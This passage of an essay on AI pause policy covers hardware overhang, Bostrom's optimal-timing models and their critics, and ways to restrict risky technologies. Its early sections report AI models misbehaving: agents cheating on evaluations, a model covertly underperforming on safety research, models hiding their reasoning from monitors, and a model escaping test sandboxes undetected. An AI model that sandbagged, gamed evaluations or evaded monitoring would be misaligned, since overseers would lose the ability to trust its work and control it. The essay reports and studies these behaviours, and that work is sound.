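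They would also have to check the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers who missed such errors would end the pause believing they had succeeded, whereas developers who knew they had no solution could ask for more time.

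Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a more troubling result in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI found that Astra, its own model, did worse on programming tasks when they were described as safety research. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist, compared with about 16% on matched tasks described as capabilities work. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half.

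OpenAI's monitors had not flagged this behaviour as misalignment, and Astra's written reasoning seldom contained a decision to do less. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic, and suggested that the model might find such tasks suspect but not want to refuse them openly. Whatever the reason, developers who rely on AI labour during a late pause could get much less safety research than they expect.

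### Watching more capable systems

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning, or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this oversight might weaken. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models before release. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

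One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down its working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about six minutes. When a model works this way, there is no written reasoning to monitor.

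AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. When an escape required the most complicated actions, the monitor nearly always caught it.

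OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well its models can change what their reasoning shows when told to. For passages several hundred words long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. AISI gave no figure for how often the models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI is also looking into methods that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words.

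These results weaken the case for waiting until the last moment to pause. A more advanced model is a better guide to the dangerous one that might follow, but researchers learn less from it if they cannot see how it reaches its answers or whether it is performing at its full ability. It may be most useful to pause somewhat earlier, while monitors still catch most misbehaviour, and improving monitoring would be a sensible use of the time.

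OpenAI has already tried a pause of this sort on a small scale. In August 2026 it said it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor its models, as Greg Bensinger reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026). The next month it released GPT-6 Astra without having solved the monitoring problem, warning that the model was more likely to conceal its reasoning.

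### Hardware overhang

A pause can also make the next advance more abrupt by creating a hardware overhang. Suppose governments forbid developers to train any model larger than the largest that exists. Factories keep making chips, and companies keep buying them to run existing models. After a few years, a developer has the means to do a far larger training run than anyone has attempted. When the pause ends, the developer could go straight to that size. Safety researchers would then have no intermediate models to study, in which they might have found the same problems in a milder form.

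Grace mentions a possible reason to go fast now instead of slowing down. If the money available for hardware grows regardless of what developers do, spending it as it becomes available leaves less room for a leap later. It would also give researchers more time with systems that are advanced enough to learn from but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

AI development has never halted generally, so nobody has measured what happens after a halt. But it has advanced suddenly when researchers began using hardware that was already widely available. For years, people bought graphics chips to play video games, and few researchers trained large neural networks on them. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two of these chips for about a week to train a network for a leading image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. A large new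 collection of labelled pictures also contributed to the improvement.

The harm from an overhang depends on when the pause comes and what happens to chips during it. Suppose the computing power a developer can afford for one training run doubles every year, and AI becomes dangerous at 64 times today's level, which developers would reach in six years without a pause. Better chips and higher spending each multiply computing power by about 1.4 a year. The table compares a four-year pause that starts now with one that starts in five years, when developers have reached 32 times today's level.

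| Start of pause | Affordable computing power during the pause | Jump when the pause ends | Delay to dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Doubles every year | 16-fold | None |
| Now | Grows only through better chips | 4-fold | 2 years |
| Now | Stays level | None | 4 years |
| In five years | Doubles every year | 16-fold | 3 years |
| In five years | Grows only through better chips | 4-fold | 3 years |
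| In five years | Stays level | None | 4 years |

If computing power keeps doubling, the early pause gains no time. In year four, developers can afford 16 times today's computing power, the same as without a pause, and dangerous AI still arrives in year six. Researchers also lose four years of experience with intermediate systems.

The late pause does gain time, because it covers the date on which AI would have become dangerous. But its end is more dangerous, since the first training run afterwards could use 512 times today's computing power, eight times the dangerous level. Anyone who wants to pause late therefore has to plan the restart as carefully as the pause itself.

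Lower investment would make the jump smaller. A company that cannot train larger models has less reason to buy chips, though demand for its existing models may keep it buying. Investors who expect the pause to end soon may keep building data centres to prepare. Limits on chips would work more directly, and in the example they turn a useless early pause into a full four-year delay. They would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If such discoveries each year halved the computing power needed, four years of them would have the same effect as a 16-fold increase in chips.

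Practical difficulties would also slow the restart. A developer that could afford a run 16 times larger would still have to connect the chips, supply them with electricity and deal with faults that no one has seen at that scale. Experience from smaller runs helps with this, but nobody would have gained any during the pause.

Governments could also restore the intermediate steps by lifting the pause in stages. They might allow training runs to double in size every six months, with safety tests before each increase, so that a 16-fold increase would take two years. Researchers would then have four chances to find a problem before the largest run. However, governments would have to keep monitoring developers for two years after the pause would otherwise have ended.

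## What waiting costs and how long it is worth

Governments that delay a dangerous technology also postpone the good it would do. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would cure disease and ageing, most of those people would die because of a year's delay. For anyone who expects molecular nanotechnology to bring such cures, the same deaths count against delaying it.

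Delay also costs income. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. After ten years, people's incomes would be 2.6 times today's with AI and 1.2 times today's without it. Even if AI then arrived and growth rose to 10%, their incomes would remain less than half what they would have been without the delay. This loss matters less the richer people already are, because extra money does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

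Meanwhile, people remain exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### When to stop waiting

A simple model shows how to weigh deaths during a delay against a safer launch. Suppose a technology will end ordinary death if its launch succeeds and kill everyone if it fails. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year before the launch, and *r*(*t*) the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens in year *t*. The chance that a person alive today lives until the launch and then survives it is

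(chance of living until *t*) × (1 − *r*(*t*))

Another year of waiting cuts the first factor by the fraction *m*. It raises the second by the yearly fall in *r* divided by 1 − *r*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

(yearly fall in *r*) / (1 − *r*) > *m*

Suppose *m* is 1% and the risk starts at 20%. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it to 18%. The chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which is well above the 1% of people who die that year. After seven years the risk is 9.6%, and another year still brings a relative gain of slightly more than 1%. After eight years the risk is 8.6% and another year brings a gain of only 0.94%, so the best wait is about eight years. Of every 100 people alive at the start, about 84 can then expect to reach the safe future, compared with 80 if the launch happens at once.

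If the risk falls by only 2% a year, the first year takes it from 20% to 19.6%, a relative gain of 0.5% in the chance of survival. Twice as many people die in that year as the extra safety saves, so no wait of any length is worthwhile.

Other catastrophes add to *m*. If they kill another 0.2% of people a year on average, the best wait in the first example drops from eight years to six. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes molecular nanotechnology among the dangers that delaying superintelligence would prolong. It also offers the rule of thumb that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others. But a high risk from AI is a reason to wait only if that risk falls during the wait.

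### Launching now or never

Bostrom develops the same kind of reasoning in much more detail. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will die a little later without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

He restricts the analysis to the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

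His first model offers only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he gives the average person another 40 years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

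(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good, and to 93% if it were ten times as good. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was discussed on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety post. One reader took the model to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom replied that this would be a highly misleading way to put it, because the model leaves out so much that matters.

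### Choosing a date

A society can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk shrinks by the same fraction *g* each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *k* = −ln(1 − *g*). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*r*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

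If today's risk, *r*₀, is already below *r*\*, launching at once is best. Otherwise the best wait is ln(*r*₀/*r*\*)/*k* years. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 16.9 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
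| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31.4-year figure corrects a misprint in the paper, which a LessWrong reader found by rerunning the model. In the model, never launching is best if the risk is 99% and safety makes no progress.

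Long waits are best only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, people die during the wait with little gain in safety. Even at a 50% risk, the best policy is to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1% a year.

Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of short waits. He chose it because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old. A 2.5% rate means about 205 million deaths in the first year of waiting, more than three times the real number. Even with a rate of 1%, which is still above the real one, his formula gives a best wait of 8.6 years when the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth a year, compared with eight months in his table.

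The best wait also depends on how long people would live after a successful launch. If life expectancy rose from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the best wait in the same case would be nearly 11 years, even with his death rate of 2.5%.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3%, so that each year of life counts for about 3% less than the year before it. At that rate, his 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never then drops from 97% to 44%. The high break-even risk in the simple model therefore comes mostly from the promise of a very long life, and it applies only to people who value the year 3000 about as much as next year.

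Life after a successful launch might also be better. If it were twice as good, the break-even risk would go back up to 72%. Even if it were a thousand times as good, that would not always be a reason to launch immediately, because people would still want to improve their chances of reaching it.

Finally, most people consider a life twice as long to be less than twice as valuable. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a curve, based on health economics surveys, on which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable.

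The table adds these adjustments one after another. Each column gives the risk today and how much it falls each year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falls 10% a year | 50% risk, falls 10% a year | 50% risk, falls 1% a year | 80% risk, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
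| And life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
| And longer lives worth less per year | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Even with all three adjustments, people would accept very large risks. They would launch at a risk of 18% in the first column and 48% in the third. But the best wait in the third column ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions that reasonable people disagree about. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

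### Fast to capability, then a short pause

This section has so far assumed that safety work progresses steadily each year. In his more elaborate model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can build superintelligence yet, so researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, developers could launch it but hold back, so researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work.

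He expects this to bring rapid progress that soon slows. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

The next table gives the best pause at the start of the second phase, with all three adjustments. The risk falls by 5% a year during the first phase.

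| Time until superintelligence is possible | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

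Most of the best pauses last from a few months to a little over a year. However, 14 of the 20 last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumed that safety progress would slow. In the model, the best time to stop waiting is when progress slows, but he had to guess when that would be. If the burst of fast safety progress lasted five years, the best pause would often last about as long. If AI models that hide their reasoning made the burst much weaker, there would be less reason to save the pause for the end.

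Bostrom also lets society shorten the first phase. If superintelligence is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best plan in his model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. The only downside of hurrying that he models is losing the safety progress researchers would have made in the skipped years. The model leaves out extra mistakes by rushed developers and the loss of time for governments to prepare, so it is bound to favour speed.

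The death rate may change too. If AI just short of superintelligence helped people make biological weapons, waiting would become more dangerous and the best pause would be shorter. A treatment for ageing would have the opposite effect. Suppose superintelligence is possible now, the risk is 80%, and new medicine has already cut the death rate to that of healthy young adults. The best pause is then 18 years instead of 6.3, or 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

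Developers would not know the risk exactly, so Bostrom adds safety tests. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing each test, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a clear warning. Developers then do best to base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. When superintelligence is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

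He advises moving quickly towards superintelligence and then being ready to slow down before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong in ways he did not model.

### Whose wishes count

The best launch date differs from person to person. An early launch may be an 85-year-old's only chance at a much longer life, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a society that prioritizes the worst off should therefore launch sooner.

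Bostrom argues that old age seems like a natural end mainly because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. This is his answer to the possible objection that a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life, so the young, who have more to lose, should count for more. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

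The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long written about risks from AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it measures how long and how well people live but largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

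The comparison with surgery is weak here because a patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life, while a failed launch would also kill everyone who had refused the risk. When the AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs is useful whoever makes the decision. That is a reason to do the calculation, but it does not give anyone the right to act on it.

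Kulveit also pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that such wishes matter. The paper discusses concern for relatives, which he thinks may roughly cancel out because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. A wish for humanity to continue isn't offset in this way, and he left it for possible later work on minimising the risk of extinction.

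Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, went further and called the moral view behind the paper "deeply sociopathic". He argued that, under this view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far less on storing nuclear waste safely than on amenities for people today. Habryka accepted that governments favour the living, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right, and the distinction greatly affects the results.

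One LessWrong reader tested Bostrom's analysis by assuming that people care modestly about future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, Bostrom's eight-month wait gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years. The longer wait would cut the risk from about 19% to about 6% and leave them with a life expectancy of 1,008 years.

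Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom calculated what would happen if ordinary medicine defeated ageing, but did not estimate how likely this is. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in medicine or in cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) would justify a longer wait, but he thought medicine had made slow progress so far and that very few people choose cryonics. The models also leave out futures worse than death, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the AI, and assume that everyone would get the longer life.

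Häggström's last complaint is about how people will use the paper. He argues that disclaiming any policy advice lets Bostrom make a bold case for speed and then retreat to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that people may well quote him in this way. Some had already done so. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, praised him for endorsing that cause.

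### Counting future generations

Bostrom's earlier work supports the opposite policy. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that a person who counts every future life equally should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Civilisation might last billions of years, so even ten million years would be less than 1% of its future. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom valued reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives.

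The stopping rule still works on this view, but *m* is now the chance each year that something else destroys humanity during the wait. This chance replaces the death rate because the death of an individual, however sad, does not end humanity's future, and it is far lower than the death rate. These figures are again only illustrations, and the risk from the launch starts at 20%.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Best wait if the risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if it falls 2% a year |
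|---|---|---|
| 1% of people die | 8 years | No wait |
| 0.1% chance of extinction | 29 years | 72 years |
| 0.01% chance of extinction | 51 years | 183 years |

When the risk falls by only 2% a year, people who count only those now alive should launch immediately, while people who count future generations should wait until most of those now alive have died. The two groups could disagree about this even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

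The first column shows what each side would give up. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI will destroy humanity. Waiting 29 years instead of eight raises humanity's chance of survival from about 91% to 96%. But of every 100 people alive today, about 74 can expect to reach the safe future, compared with 84 after the shorter wait, a loss of some 800 million people in all.

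Some philosophers would refuse this trade because people who never exist lose nothing. But they would still have to count many people who are not yet alive, since about 130 million are born each year and a launch in 2040 would endanger children born before then as much as anyone else. Those who favour the longer wait face a different problem, because almost any sacrifice by the living can seem justified if the future is large enough. They also have to assume that safety work will keep making progress for decades and that the delay will hold, and neither is certain.

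I would expect most people to fall somewhere between these views.

### Weighing growth against survival

Economists have also studied how much risk greater wealth can justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considered a society whose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The society can switch the AI off at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. He assumed that a year of life is now worth six times a person's annual consumption.

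One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption, at a 1% risk of losing everything. The society should therefore keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. The relative value of a year of life rises as the society grows richer, because people have more to lose and less use for extra money. How long it takes to reach that point depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people grow richer.

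If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. In that case, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction.

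As Bostrom notes, Jones found that people can accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. A rich person has little use for another car but may still want another decade of life. This is why Bostrom, who counts years of life, reaches far more permissive results than a model that counts only money. Lost income alone is a fairly weak reason to accept a serious risk of extinction, at least in countries that are already rich, so the case for haste rests mainly on the hope of saving lives.

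Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with Philip Trammell, offers a different argument for speed. In its model, new technology makes people richer but also creates dangers, and society can spend some of its income on safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The yearly risk of extinction first rises and then falls. Faster growth may raise the risk at first, but it gets society through the dangerous period sooner. If that period carries a risk of 0.2% a year, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from about 10% to about 5%.

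This argument assumes that governments will spend the extra wealth sensibly on safety. It also works best for state risks, but the danger of launching the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk. The model is therefore a better argument against slowing the whole economy than against delaying superintelligence.

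## Ways to slow a technology and what each requires

Getting people to delay a technology is harder than calculating how long they should wait. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler considered seven strategies for dealing with nanotechnology and advanced AI. He rejected each as a complete answer but used parts of most of them in his own plan.

### Drexler's seven strategies

Researchers could refuse to do dangerous work. Drexler thought this would change little, because others would carry on. Citizens could press their own government to suppress the research. Drexler considered this worse than useless, because such a campaign succeeds only where the public has power over the government, so it could leave a more repressive state in the lead.

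He thought a worldwide ban that governments could verify was more promising, but he saw two obstacles. First, negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, which sets work on them apart from other activities, but nanotechnology grows out of biochemistry, and AI out of ordinary computing, by small steps that each bring medical, military or commercial benefits. Second, secret work would be harder for inspectors to limit. They can limit the size of a secret nuclear force because reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, whereas replicators are microscopic and software has no physical form.

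A great power could try to suppress the research by force, but it would have to conquer and occupy nuclear-armed rivals. Everyone else would then have to trust it to suppress its own research too, and to monitor the whole world forever.

The democracies could also race ahead alone. Drexler doubted that they could keep such a large project secret, and feared that Soviet leaders who learned of it might attack while they still could. He also doubted that a balance of power would last. A country could once fall several years behind its rival and keep a rough military balance, but he thought that a lag of one day could be fatal with replicators. Their number could double 86 times in a day at his estimate of 1,000 seconds per copy.

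Finally, the two blocs could develop the technologies together. Drexler thought this might be no harder to negotiate than arms control, because a verified ban would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly anyway. But he compared the result to two gunmen with their weapons drawn, who are equal in power but can each win by shooting first.

### Active shields

Drexler's own plan was to build active shields, automated defences made of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. But people would need assemblers to build the shields, and a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system able to stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. So for some time people would be able to build the weapon but not the defence. Drexler wanted selective delay to get the world through that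 period.

Much of the delay would come from how the leading group handled its own assemblers. It would keep replicators behind several walls or in space, and design them to stop after a fixed number of copies or to need a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. The public would get limited assemblers, which make only certain products, so few people would have a reason to develop their own. Scientists would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would burn their contents if anyone broke in. The group could also destroy its records of how it made the first crude assemblers, so rivals would have to rediscover the method.

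Drexler called these no more than delaying tactics. He expected that somebody seeking power would eventually succeed, and thought only totalitarian policing could prevent it for good. A sealed laboratory would also let information out, so somebody could perfect a replicator inside one and keep the design until they obtained an unrestricted assembler.

The plan also depends heavily on AI. Drexler imagined automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than human engineers, so a one-year lead would give the shield builders a million years' worth of design work. But they could trust the shield only if they could trust the AI that designed it. Drexler was fairly optimistic about that because he expected designers to build AI from many independent parts that check one another. These checks work only if the parts don't share faults, and AI models trained by similar methods on similar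 data may well share them.

Drexler's plan for surviving nanotechnology requires safe AI at about the same time, which brings him close to Yudkowsky's view of the order in which the two technologies should arrive. Without AI engineers, the leading group would have to keep its lead until humans designed something like an immune system, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### How many people have to cooperate

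In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money for a particular task. A majority strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the countries in the United Nations. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects.

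Yudkowsky believed that speeding up a technology is a local task, while slowing one requires the cooperation of a majority and halting one requires the cooperation of nearly everyone. He considered strategies that need unanimous cooperation unworkable. He thought those that need a majority sometimes succeed for people who can spend decades on them, but that raising a hundred million dollars is vastly easier than changing global politics.

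The amount of cooperation needed for safety depends on how much harm one defector can do, which people cannot choose. If a majority of Friendly AIs could protect humanity from a few hostile ones, a law that most developers obeyed might be enough. Yudkowsky suggested that such a law could require developers to report how they keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise them when their AIs cause damage. If a single AI could destroy humanity in spite of the Friendly ones, and nothing could stop people from building more, each new AI would add to the risk and one would eventually destroy humanity.

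This classification is based on how many people must be persuaded, which can make slowing a technology look harder than it is. If every developer depends on a part that only one company makes, the government that controls that company can slow them all without persuading a majority.

Yudkowsky's preference for local action led him in 2001 to a policy he called selective support, which means choosing the technology you want to come first and supporting its development. He pointed out that each additional supporter does some good, while a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has the political power to pass one. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, started its own Friendly AI project and tried to persuade other developers to adopt its ideas.

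Selective support doesn't buy time, though, so it does little for safety work that hiring more people cannot speed up. It may also make dangerous AI arrive sooner, since people who try to build Friendly AI learn a lot about building AI.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that safe AI would need the political process and called overlooking this a fundamental error. In a mailing-list exchange later the same month, Yudkowsky challenged him to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. Hibbard answered that his argument rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate.

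That did not meet the challenge, but supporters of regulation can now propose a much more specific rule, one that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computing power. A government could probably enforce it against large projects for now, because they need chips that very few companies can make.

### Seven instruments

Supporters of delay have a range of practical instruments, from withholding money to negotiating a treaty.

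| Instrument | Who acts | What they restrict | How others notice a breach | What usually defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing funds | Governments, foundations, investors | Money for research | Published budgets and papers | Another funder |
| Voluntary moratorium | Researchers or companies | Named experiments or products | Colleagues and publications | Outsiders, or a member who gains by leaving |
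| Technical guidelines | Professional bodies | Unsafe designs | Examining the device | People who intend harm |
| Licensing | A national regulator | Work without a permit | Inspections and records | Work abroad, or too small to notice |
| Liability | Legislatures and courts | Nothing directly, but developers pay for damage | The damage itself | Damage too large to pay for |
| Export controls | Governments of supplier countries | Sales to certain buyers | Trade data, tips, checks on buyers | Smuggling, rental and substitutes |
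| Verified treaty | The states able to do the work | The same activity in every member state | Inspectors, satellites, whistleblowers | Non-members, hidden sites, withdrawal |

Withholding funding works best on a technology that is expensive and far from profitable. That describes molecular nanotechnology, but not AI. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, observed that even the 2008 global recession had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development. Opponents can also make a technology unprofitable without banning it. Nielsen thinks opposition to nuclear power plausibly raised costs so much that some promising reactor types were never built.

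A voluntary moratorium needs no law, so researchers can start one quickly. It suits a small field in which people know one another's work and would notice if a colleague carried on, but works much less well in a commercial race, where each company has to trust that its rivals have stopped.

Technical guidelines, such as the Foresight Institute's, mainly prevent accidents. A careful engineer can build a replicator that stops after ten copies, but someone who wants a weapon will leave out that limit.

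Licensing gives a regulator power over everyone in a country, including the careless. Yudkowsky argued that a review board does some good if at least one leading project is less competent than the board, but does harm when it forces its own ideas on all the others. He expected legislators to choose rules that sound tough, such as commands that an AI supposedly cannot override. He preferred to rely on the smartest researchers being at the most advanced projects. But people who are good at building AI are not necessarily careful with it, especially if a competitor is close behind.

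Liability leaves developers free to decide what is safe and makes them pay if they are wrong. It fails for the largest dangers because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion.

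Only a treaty can bind rival states to the same limit. Turchin and colleagues considered an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They thought it would need the power to use force, and tighter and faster controls than the nuclear agency's. Such an agency, in their view, would amount to a world government, and they expected it to win support only after a spectacular accident. A treaty that covered only the largest computing sites could be enforced by a much less powerful agency, at least while dangerous projects depended on such sites.

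Even strong inspection rights may go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no state has ever used this right.

### What makes a technology easy to restrict

Licensing, export controls and treaties work much better if the line between allowed and forbidden work is clear, the facilities are visible, the work needs scarce inputs, and few actors can do it.

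| Condition | Nuclear weapons material | Molecular nanotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Fairly clear, though a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also do it for bombs | None, because it grows out of ordinary chemistry and biology | None in the research itself, but governments can set a limit on computing power |
| Visible facilities | Usually | Unknown for the first assembler, and perhaps none afterwards | The largest data centres are visible, small ones are not |
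| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None known | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Few capable actors | Mostly states | Nobody yet | A few companies, with others following |

A ban fails if any one actor breaks it, so covering more actors makes it less likely to last. If each actor has an independent 2% chance of breaking the ban in any year, a ban on five actors has a 36% chance of lasting ten years, and a ban on fifty actors has the same chance of lasting one year.

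Molecular nanotechnology does worst in this comparison, and it would become much harder to restrict once the first assembler exists. Building that assembler may require a large team with special equipment, which other governments would have some chance of noticing. Afterwards, it could make more assemblers from common materials. Anyone who wants to delay nanotechnology therefore has to do most of the delaying before the first assembler is built. This is not very hard at present, because few people are trying to build one.

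Frontier AI is easier to restrict than Drexler expected in 1986. He worried about a program in a hacker's basement, but today's leading models need enormous data centres. Bostrom argued in 2002 that a ban on a profitable technology could hardly be watertight, but he was referring to technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants, and AI now relies on some of the most specialised plants in the world.

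This advantage may not last. Nielsen points out that tiny teams can often outperform a frontier system a few years after a huge team built it.

### Chips as a scarce input

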